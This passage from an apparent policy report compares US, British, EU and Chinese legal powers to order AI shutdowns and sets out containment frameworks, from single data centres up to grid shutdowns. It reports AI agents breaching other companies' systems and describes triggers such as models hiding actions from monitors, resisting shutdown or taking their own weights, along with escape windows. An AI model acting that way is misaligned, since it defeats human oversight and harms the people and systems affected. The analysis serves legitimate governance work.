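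Even if the letter was lawful, it would not help in the test case. Americans could still legally use both models, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not quickly check nationality. A company with reliable identity checks could have kept the models running in the United States. The order would also have locked out some of the people best able to repair a faulty model, since many AI researchers in the United States are foreign. The episode did show that a developer can withdraw a model used by a very large number of people within hours, at least while the model runs only on servers the developer controls.

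The shutdown had effects well beyond Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that companies whose software sent requests automatically to Fable 5 could lose service even if they had no foreign staff. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. A government planning for a real emergency should expect the same disruption and have a list of the essential services that depend on each model.

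The administration had used different powers against Anthropic earlier in the year. After a dispute over military uses of the company's models, the Defense Department designated it a supply chain risk under two procurement statutes and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of the designations and the contractor ban, finding that they violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, so the department can still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. These powers concern what the government buys and from whom, so the government could not use them to make Anthropic switch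 off a model for anyone else.

### The June order on reviewing models before release

On 2 June, ten days before the Commerce letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directs agencies to protect federal systems against attacks that use AI and to set up a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on which trusted partners will get it early. The purpose section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and the framework gives officials no power to block a release or stop a running model. An executive order could create such a power over private companies only if a statute authorized it.

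Officials have nevertheless hinted at consequences for companies that stay out. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The framework is voluntary in law, but a developer has to consider that it could receive a letter like Anthropic's. Early testing could still help in an emergency, because officials who had examined a model before its release would not have to rely entirely on the developer to explain it. It does not help with a model that escapes before the developer has offered it for review.

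### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to be technically able to stop their models and would authorize the secretary of homeland security to order them to do so, but the government would not be able to shut the models down directly.

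The text before the U.S. House of Representatives covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. If renting one chip costs $2.50 an hour, that is 40 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for 83 days. Because the threshold is in dollars, a model could fall below it as computing gets cheaper, without becoming any safer. The text applies only if the company also offers the technology to outside users and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial projects are exempt. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would revise both definitions every year.

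The secretary could issue an order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The harms that would require a report (ten deaths or $100 million in damage) would also justify an order, but some triggers require no harm. They include an AI system hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism, interfering with a shutdown, changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission. Read literally, the bill covers any pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, which would include many minor failures.

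The order must be proportionate to the incident, which is the main protection against overreaction. The secretary could have the company suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, stop the model from running or shut it down altogether. When CISA writes the rules on technical capability, it must also consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an earlier version. A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials could then inspect its premises.

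If the secretary issues an order at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the company asks at the last moment, the secretary has until the following Monday to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill puts no time limit on the order.

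The bill would set penalties of up to $2 million a day for violating its general duties and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, in each case after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. These sums are modest for the largest developers. Anthropic announced in May that its annual revenue rate had passed $47 billion, or about $129 million a day, so the higher penalty would be less than a sixth of its daily revenue. A company that expected to lose more than that by withdrawing its best model might prefer to pay. The bill would also let the attorney general go to a federal court, which is probably the more effective sanction because managers who defy a judge's order can go to prison for contempt.

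One clause could badly weaken the penalties. Under it, a violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for faulty paperwork, but a company whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency could claim the same 30 days. Congress should exclude emergency orders from the clause.

More basically, the secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred and which company's system was involved. Officials could not honestly make that finding while the cause of a crisis is still unknown. The bill lets CISA require companies to be ready to act on "a credible risk", but it allows orders only after an incident has occurred. Congress could authorize a short precautionary pause based on reasonable suspicion. The pause would lapse after a day or two unless the secretary made the full finding, which would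 limit the damage from a mistaken order.

### Whether the Act would have reached the Hugging Face breach

The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it, because its exemption for structured testing limits both the power to give orders and the duty to report. Anadolu Agency therefore described the breach as a warning of what AI systems could do, not necessarily an incident that would have activated the law. The exemption should not apply once agents are in another company's computers, since it would then protect a developer whose containment had failed. CISA could not settle by rule whether the exemption applies in such cases, because it may revise the definitions of covered companies and technology but not of a covered incident.

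It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. According to Anadolu Agency, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced system still in internal testing carried out the attack. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, which would exclude the one in testing. The text also allows a wider reading. A company qualifies by selling one sufficiently large system, and the secretary may then give it orders about the technology involved in an incident. The bill defines that technology by computing cost alone. On this reading, OpenAI would qualify through its commercial products, and the secretary could also give it orders about its unreleased models.

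The revenue test could leave even some released models uncovered. If "such technology" means a single model, one released in 2026 would have no 2025 revenue, so a company's newest and most capable product might not be covered until the next calendar year or later. This problem disappears if the phrase means a company's whole line of models. Lawyers would argue about the meaning during an emergency unless Congress or CISA clarified it first.

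Even a better-drafted bill would not have stopped the breach, because the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for a week by the time OpenAI discovered that they were its own. An order could still have suspended further tests until OpenAI had fixed its monitoring. The secretary also could not have used the bill against Modal or the storage company whose services the agents had used as staging posts, because an order goes only to the developer or operator that meets the coverage tests.

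For the same reason, the bill would do little about a model that anyone can download. Lieu has said that the bill in its current form does not apply to open-weight models, according to an article on his office's website.

### Rival bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler measure in September, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down, but the company would decide when to use it. The requirement would help a developer that wanted to stop its model but otherwise couldn't. It would not address the test case, where the developer is able to stop the model and refuses.

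On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He worried that the requirement would extend to search engines and medical software, and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. The Senate never voted on the bill itself, so the episode is little evidence of how a majority would vote.

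Paul's concern applies less to the House bill, whose cost and revenue thresholds exclude most medical software. But a hospital program built on a large company's model would still fail if the government shut that model down. The House bill lists moving such services to an earlier version of the model as an option. Doing that first is better than exempting medicine altogether, because the model could be just as dangerous while a hospital was using it.

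The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is mainly about prevention. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the bill's principles as internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent evaluation. These could make an emergency less likely, but none gives an official the power to stop a running system. As introduced, the bill would bar new state rules on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Lieu opposes federal rules that stop states from going further, so the two bills may compete for the same votes. A fourth proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for identifying AI agents and revoking their access, which could help an official work out who should receive an order.

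### The arguments over a shutdown power

Supporters argue that the public should not have to depend on a company's willingness or ability to stop its own product. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*) that no law guarantees that developers of the most powerful models can shut them down. The June episode strengthens the case, because officials who wanted a model withdrawn had to stretch an export law to do it, without a public finding or a clear route of appeal. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if the process is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

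Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature and would rather make monitoring mandatory. In an NBC interview quoted in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), he said that AI systems cannot yet seize computers on their own and become impossible to shut down. The July breach only partly contradicts this claim, because the agents broke into other companies' computers but could still be stopped. His objection can also be taken further than he took it, because developers can simply turn off AI systems that cannot yet escape, and a switch on the developer's servers will not reach copies elsewhere if systems ever do escape.

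This leaves out the period in between, when a dangerous system is still on its developer's servers and the developer does not want to stop it. A legal order is most useful then, before the system can escape. Gates is right that monitoring matters more in most cases, because no one can order a halt to something they have not noticed. But the two work together, since monitoring alone does not determine what happens when a company and the government disagree about the monitoring results.

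The risk of abuse is a stronger objection to a shutdown power than the claim that it is premature. A government that dislikes a company could use a safety order to punish it, and the California ruling gives a concrete reason to worry about this. The House bill has some safeguards, including a report to Congress and court review, and a letter from the Commerce Department has fewer. But the secretary who issued an order under the bill would also decide whether to reconsider it, and the bill doesn't require anyone outside the government to assess the technical evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism. In an emergency, an outside assessment would have to come after the order, but a panel of experts could report within days and a court could hear the case soon after.

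The administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promise internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a committee of their boards. Trump called this "self-policing", and the accord states only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time". Kessler told Congress in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". An informal approach is faster, and a law written now could soon be out of date. But the accord is not legally binding and does not resolve the test case. The administration also showed in June that it is willing to compel a company when it sees a danger, so it is less hands-off in practice than in its stated position. With a statute, companies would at least know in advance what could trigger an order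 and how to challenge one.

None of the bills had become law by late November. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, although PolicyRisk lists nine Democrats and two Republicans among those who had joined Lieu by early October. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. After that he would have to reintroduce the bill, but he would be in a stronger position, since Democrats won both chambers in November and have elected him to their House leadership. Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Before the elections Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, though AI is one of the few subjects on which members of both parties have been proposing similar laws.

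## Legal power to order a shutdown in Britain, the European Union and China

The American bills deal with models that belong to American companies and usually run on servers those companies control. Most other governments cannot assume that a model's developer will be in their own country, because the companies that build the most capable models are mainly in the United States and China. A British or French minister might have to respond to a model whose developer, weights and servers are all abroad. China has its own developers but could have the same problem with an American model.

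The table compares who could give a shutdown order, who would have to obey it, what would trigger it and how fast it could take effect. The second and third rows describe proposals that were not law in early December 2026.

| Power | Who gives the order | Who must obey | Trigger | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (Britain) | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister alone if that would take too long | Anyone in Britain whom the emergency regulations cover | A threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or to security from war or terrorism | Possibly hours, once lawyers have drafted the regulations |
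| Amendment NC12 (Britain, proposed by MPs) | Secretary of state | Data centre operators | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system helped to compromise an important network and that this poses a catastrophic risk | At once, if earlier regulations have created the power |
| Vendor-related directions (Britain, proposed by the government) | Secretary of state | Listed organisations, such as providers of essential services | A national security risk from a supplier's products | After consultation, which the minister can sometimes skip |
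| AI Act (European Union) | European Commission | Developer of a general-purpose model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | More than two weeks with a prior hearing, perhaps days without one |
| Emergency Response Law (China) | The government in charge of the response, from county level up to the State Council | Businesses and residents in the area | A sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society | At once |
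| Cybersecurity Law (China) | Cyberspace regulators, police and other authorities | Network operators | A cybersecurity incident | At once |

### Britain's general emergency law

Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, ministers can make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that can do nearly anything an Act of Parliament can. The most relevant of the Act's three kinds of emergency is an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, including loss of life and disruption to health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water and energy. An AI system that disabled hospitals or the power grid would meet this test. So would a faulty software update with the same effects, so ministers could act before anyone had found the cause.

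The security ground is narrower because it covers only war and terrorism. A runaway AI system that was secretly copying intelligence files would count as neither, so ministers would have to argue that it also threatened human welfare or the environment.

The emergency must have happened or be about to happen, and the need for regulations must be urgent. Existing law must be inadequate or too slow, and the regulations must be proportionate. Within those limits, ministers can ban activities and confiscate or destroy property. They could order a data centre to switch off a model, or take over the building. Normally the monarch makes the regulations at a meeting of the Privy Council, but a senior minister can make them alone if arranging the meeting would cause serious delay. The minister must state in writing what the emergency is and why the conditions are met. The regulations lapse unless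 Parliament approves them within seven days.

The Act is a last resort, and ministers chose other legislation even for the Covid-19 pandemic. They would probably look first at narrower powers. Under the Communications Act 2003, for example, a minister can direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a telecoms company's services to protect public safety or national security.

Neither law requires data centres to prepare for a shutdown order. If ministers issued one at night, the staff on duty might not know which machines ran the model or whether the order was genuine.

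### The Sobel amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a dedicated shutdown power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. He worked on it with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Eleven other MPs signed it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. The full text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

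A secretary of state could order the shutdown of a whole data centre or of one AI system running there. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important network or information system, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. The amendment defines a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, severe and large-scale harm to human life, or significant damage to national security, defence or intelligence. The power would also cover criminal misuse, because the AI system would not have to be acting on its own.

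This trigger suits the early hours of a crisis better than the one in the American AI Kill Switch Act, because a British minister could act on a reasonable belief and before the catastrophe happens. Under the American act, the secretary of homeland security must first determine that an incident has occurred.

The amendment is narrower in other ways. The British minister could act only after a network had been compromised, whereas the American bill covers a model that hides its actions from a monitoring mechanism. The amendment also applies only to AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services. Read literally, this excludes a model still in internal testing, like the prototype that did most of the hacking in July.

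Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, set up a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. Failing to do so would be a crime. If officials reasonably believed that an operator was committing or about to commit this crime, they could close the premises and turn off the systems themselves. The proposal's text requires written notice only of action that officials have already taken, although Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* described a duty to give operators as much notice as possible. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation. The minister would have to report any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days.

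The duty to prepare is the amendment's most useful part, since ministers could already order a shutdown under the Civil Contingencies Act if the emergency was bad enough. But the drafting weakens the amendment, because its first line provides that regulations "may confer" the power on the secretary of state. Even if Parliament passed the amendment, no minister could use the new power until the government had made those regulations, and a government that disliked the idea could choose never to make them.

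### The Lords amendment and the government's answer

The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025) completed its Commons stages on 16 June 2026 without Sobel's clause and moved to the Lords the next day. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a shutdown power in the Lords. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* quotes him calling it a "vital safety net", a democratically accountable way to halt a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. He stressed that ministers would use it only as a last resort. Sobel was planning a separate AI Security Bill that would go much further and in effect stop the development of superintelligent AI.

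The Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, rejected the idea in September. A spokesperson told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Parliament can pass an amendment the government opposes, but rarely does when the government has a large Commons majority.

Meanwhile, the government was seeking a power that could partly serve the same purpose. Baroness Lloyd of Effra's clauses in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would create "vendor-related directions". If using a supplier's product created a risk to national security, a minister could tell a hospital trust or an energy company to stop using it, disable it or remove it. The supplier could be based anywhere and provide the service from abroad.

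These clauses seem to be aimed at untrustworthy suppliers, not runaway software. Lord Holmes, quoted in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, called the result a "parallel high-risk vendor regime". But nothing in the wording excludes an AI model. The minister would have to consult the user and the supplier where practicable, unless that would harm national security. The minister would also have to give the user a reasonable time to comply. Regulations would have to list the organisations covered. Both Houses would normally approve that list in advance, so the government would do well to have it ready before a crisis. The clauses do refer to a quicker procedure for urgent cases.

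Part 4 of the bill also lets ministers give security directions to individual organisations that the bill regulates, which will include data centres. A minister could perhaps use such a direction to make a data centre stop hosting a dangerous model. If so, the government's bill already contains much of what Sobel wanted, but not the exercises, the secure line or the report to Parliament within a week.

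In October the government added a clause on AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how such incidents happen and stop them from recurring. In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused, and that Parliament would have very little time to examine it. The complaint about parliamentary scrutiny is reasonable. But without a power to inspect, a minister who must show that an order is necessary would get most of the evidence from the developer.

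The bill had not become law by 1 December, when the government promised in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* to pass it and to table a further amendment committing ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had just ordered an investigation into a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he suspected AI tools had made possible. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were still considering in October how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents.

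### The European Commission's powers over models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It works through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. A full case would go through five steps:

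1. The AI Office learns of a danger. The source could be a developer's incident report, a complaint from a company that builds on the model, or a "qualified alert" from the Act's panel of independent scientists.
2. The Office asks the developer for documents and information and sets a deadline. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first.
3. If the documents are not enough, or if the model may pose a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
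4. The Commission can request that the developer obey the rules, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This procedure suits a dispute that lasts for months. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the fourth step, so the Commission would normally have to wait at least two weeks after the Office finished its evaluation and invited comments. The evaluation has no fixed length, but testing an unfamiliar model properly could easily take longer than two weeks.

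The Commission could skip much of this in an emergency. The dialogue is optional, and in urgent cases the developer gets its hearing afterwards. The Commission may not need an evaluation either. The Act requires an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk before the Commission can request measures to reduce that risk. It doesn't explicitly require this for a restriction or withdrawal, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. The Commission could therefore arguably request a withdrawal on the first day.

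A developer would certainly challenge this, arguing that officials who had not examined a model could not know that withdrawing it was proportionate. The Commission's legal position would be stronger if the AI Act let it order interim measures. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows them when users face an urgent risk of serious damage, but the AI Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

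Even a fast request would have limited force. The Commission cannot send anyone to switch off a server, and it must hear the developer again before imposing a fine. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the fine would be at most €600 million. "Withdrawal" is also a product-law term for taking a product off the market, so a developer that stopped offering its model to European customers could still run it internally.

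The European Commission can have a model withdrawn under Article 93 of the AI Act, although the process is slow. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, praises European law for relying on continuous testing and monitoring, with "no mention of a red button". That is true of Article 55, which lists developers' duties, but not of the Act as a whole.

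### What the member states keep

Under the EU treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state. A government that wanted to declare an emergency, cut power to a building or send police into a data centre would act under national law, which differs across the 27 member states.

EU law also gives member states some powers. Their market surveillance authorities, which normally deal with products such as unsafe toys and machinery, can order the withdrawal of an AI system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This power covers products built on a model, such as a hospital's triage software, but not the model itself. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, is better suited to a crisis because it lets national authorities give cloud and data centre companies binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident.

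But such companies are generally regulated by the country where they have their main EU establishment. If a model runs in Frankfurt on servers owned by a company based in Dublin, German officials may need the Irish authority to issue the instruction. They could act directly under German police or emergency law if it covers the case.

### China's powers and who would use them

Chinese officials have broader powers than British or European officials and fewer formalities to complete. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and "social security incidents", meaning threats to public order and safety. It has no separate category for AI incidents, although the national emergency plan mentions them. A blackout caused by an AI system could probably count as an accident.

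In China, the government in charge of an emergency response can restrict the use of equipment, close sites and halt business activities that might make the harm worse. In a social security incident, it can also take control of an area's electricity supply. A county government can direct the response to a small emergency, while the State Council, the cabinet, takes over the most serious ones. A local government could therefore shut a data centre even without a law on AI.

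The Cybersecurity Law deals with software more directly. After an incident, the authorities must require network operators to take the technical measures needed to remove the danger and stop it from spreading. Network operators are defined as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one, so the term includes AI developers as well as the companies that host their models. In a major public security incident, the State Council can approve temporary limits on communications across a region. Under separate rules from 2023, regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its provider breaks the law and refuses to correct the problem.

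The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, would probably give the order to shut down a single AI service. The regulator is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping heads, so a decision with national consequences would almost certainly go to the party leadership. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should set up emergency response systems for AI, according to Zhang and colleagues. "Prevent loss of control" became a principle of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework that September, but the framework is not binding, and no published rule requires any official to order the shutdown of a runaway model.

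This gap could matter because broad powers do not make local officials willing to use them. In January 2020 the mayor of Wuhan said on state television that his government had been slow to release information about the new coronavirus because it needed authorisation first. When the authorities did decide to close the city, they announced it at about 2am and stopped public transport at 10am the same day. An AI emergency could follow the same pattern, with days of hesitation and then a shutdown within hours. A mistaken order would also be hard to reverse, since a company that appealed would normally have to obey in the meantime.

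### A model hosted abroad

Suppose AI agents on servers in Texas are disrupting hospitals in another country, and the developer denies that its model is responsible. The options for that country's government depend on whether the hospitals are using the model as customers or the agents are attacking them from outside.

If the hospitals are customers, all three governments could cut the connection. Britain could make emergency regulations or, if its bill passes in the form the government wants, direct the hospitals to stop using the service. Sobel's amendment would not help, because no British data centre is involved. The European Commission could request that the developer withdraw the model from the EU market, and national authorities could act against the hospital software built on it. China could cut the connection most easily, because its regulators routinely have network operators block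 foreign websites, and the 2023 rules extend this to foreign AI services that break Chinese law.

The hospitals would then lose a service they may depend on. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the argument that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology. MPs could have acted on this in June, but they voted 255 to 77 against a clause requiring the government to publish a digital sovereignty strategy, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

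If the agents are attacking from outside, the government has no service to cancel. When this happened to Services Australia's Medicare portal, the agency could switch off only the portal itself. A government can block the addresses an attack comes from, but the agents in the July breach worked through other companies' computers, and agents that can do this can change their address. China's law lets the authorities freeze the assets of foreign organisations that seriously harm its cybersecurity, but freezing assets would not shut down a server abroad.

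The EU has somewhat more leverage here than Britain or China. If the developer also sells its model in Europe, the Commission can request changes to the model itself, and the developer might well make them everywhere rather than maintain a separate European version. This works only if the developer still controls the model and cares about the European market. Otherwise the government would need help from the United States, which has no statute written for this purpose either.

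### The objection that the system runs elsewhere

The British government's main argument against a shutdown power is that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it in other countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same point, predicting that Britain would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligent systems built in the United States.

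The sponsors reply that they designed the power for threats inside Britain. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, gave Computer Weekly two examples: someone using British data centres to launch cyberattacks, and a company developing superintelligent AI on British soil. In his view, Britain is "not truly sovereign on AI" if it cannot shut the systems down in such cases. Sobel, quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, called the gap between the threats and the country's preparedness "untenable".

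The objection is correct about the Texas case, and the sponsors have no answer to it, but the power could still be useful. If an AI system had spread to servers in ten countries, each government could argue that shutting down the servers in its own country would leave those in the other nine running. If all ten reasoned this way, nobody could stop the system. An agreement to act together would also achieve little if some of the governments lacked the legal power to carry out their part.

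How much a British shutdown power would add depends on how many dangerous systems are likely to run on British servers. Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and relies on American and Chinese models. That makes Miotti's second example less likely, at least for now. It affects his first example less, because an attacker can rent British servers from anywhere, and foreign companies also run their models in British data centres to serve customers there.

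The ThoughtSpot executive objects that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. He also says that no shutdown power would have prevented the incidents of 2026, which he blames on poor configuration and monitoring. In one of those incidents, more than 2,000 malicious packages appeared in May on RubyGems, a public library of software components, and researchers attributed them to OpenAI agents. He is probably right about prevention, but the risk of wider disruption is a weaker argument against Sobel's amendment, which would let the minister shut down a single AI system and leave the rest of the data centre running.

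## Containing an AI system, from one data centre to whole networks

A minister with the power to order a shutdown still has to decide how much to shut down. Switching off one server room inconveniences its customers, but cutting off a country's electricity could kill people and might not stop the AI system, which could be running somewhere else.

Gruetzemacher offers a detailed framework for choosing a containment measure, based on whether the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it and how much damage society should accept to contain it.

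### Circuit breakers and escalation

In an accidental loss of control, no AI system is trying to defeat its operators. Many systems may be reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, as trading programs do in a flash crash, until something breaks the connection between them. For these cases Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interruptions that people set up beforehand and can quickly reverse. American stock exchanges already use them, and normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. Nuclear reactors and power grids have similar devices, so governments could introduce them for AI with fairly little political difficulty.

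Because an adversarial AI system would adapt to a fixed interruption, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in steps, from isolating a single system to cutting networks and finally shutting down infrastructure. A more senior person authorises each successive step, which stays in force until investigators have verified that the threat is gone. The idea comes from Cold War nuclear strategy, in which a ladder of increasingly harsh moves showed an enemy how far a state would go. Here the steps are meant more to keep the response proportionate than to send signals.

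Officials could reasonably trip a circuit breaker before they know which kind of incident they face, because they can reset it. If the AI system tries to get round the breaker, they could leave it tripped.

Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that a system disconnects if something disables its breaker. This stops an AI system from keeping itself running by attacking the breaker. But an attacker could then take a service offline just by disabling its breaker, so the design suits a test environment or an AI company's servers better than a hospital.

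Circuit breakers also don't work for every kind of accident. Gruetzemacher counts as accidental "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI systems over many years until they can no longer do without them. Slow capture involves no sudden change that could trigger an automatic interruption.

### Three classes of measures

The framework sorts measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Gruetzemacher describes the measures and most of the harm listed in the table. The table also shows who would have to act, judging by who controls the equipment, and what they could observe afterwards.

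| Class | Measures | Who must carry them out | Likely harm to the public | Signs of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stop or isolate the system within one facility; monitor it more closely | The developer or data centre operator | The facility's customers lose service | No copy is running there, and the harmful activity has stopped everywhere |
| 1 | Shut down computing clusters or cloud regions; cut or divide networks; disable robots | Cloud companies, network operators and robot owners, probably in several countries | Online services and payments fail; supply chains may break down if the disruption lasts for days | The activity stops, and does not return when engineers reconnect small sections under observation |
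| 2 | Shut down power and production over wide areas | Grid operators and manufacturers, on orders from the highest political level | Medical care, food and water supplies fail, possibly for billions of people | Very hard to judge, because much of the monitoring equipment has no power either |

Class 0 measures would have been enough for the July breach, because OpenAI could stop its own agents once it knew what they were doing. Gruetzemacher thinks that unless regulation changes, only developers are likely to stop a truly adversarial system at this stage.

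The step from Class 0 to Class 1 is unlikely to be gradual. A system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many, so few incidents would require shutting down just two or three. The best time to act is a short period that Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", when a highly capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. A Class 0 or limited Class 1 measure might still work then, but a week later officials might have to choose between disrupting a whole country and leaving the system alone.

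Class 2 measures would almost certainly cause a catastrophe themselves. Gruetzemacher would reserve them for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future, and would require very strong evidence and the highest political authority. He adds that if the incident cuts leaders off from infrastructure operators, the operators might need standing instructions to shut down without further orders, or circuit breakers with extreme thresholds.

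A standing instruction to black out the grid when communications are lost is the most dangerous idea in the framework. A grid operator who has lost contact with the government cannot easily tell a rogue AI from a broken network. On 13 November a single badly installed router disrupted most of the centres that direct high-altitude flights over the United States. Under such an instruction, a similar fault could cause a national disaster. If governments want such instructions at all, they should require separate evidence of an AI system's involvement that operators could check on site.

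### Switching off one data centre

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI shutdown mechanisms with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. Refinery engineers, however, know which process to stop and where it is, while people responding to an AI incident may have to find that out first, even when they are shutting down a single data centre.

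Governments have a good chance of containing an AI system if it runs in a commercial data centre. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that nearly all AI systems currently do, so disconnecting users from the data centre or closing it would be effective. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, agree that shutting down a system confined to data centres is technically fairly straightforward. They suggest that investigators could trace a rogue system through its internet address, and that cloud companies could slow its spread by checking customers' identities. But they consider it unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers.

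Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also rated how ready the technology for each control is. The institute, based in California, wants governments to be able to halt AI development. The researchers see no technical obstacles to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or imposing controls there. Chips that report their own location got the lowest rating, which means that no working prototype exists or that important details are still undefined. A government could therefore keep an up-to-date register of large data centres now, and would need one before it could order any of them to close.

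Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could cut a data centre's power both quickly and legally, even if they had the right address. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. If the company refused to act, the realistic option would be a court order, and cutting the power would be a weak fallback.

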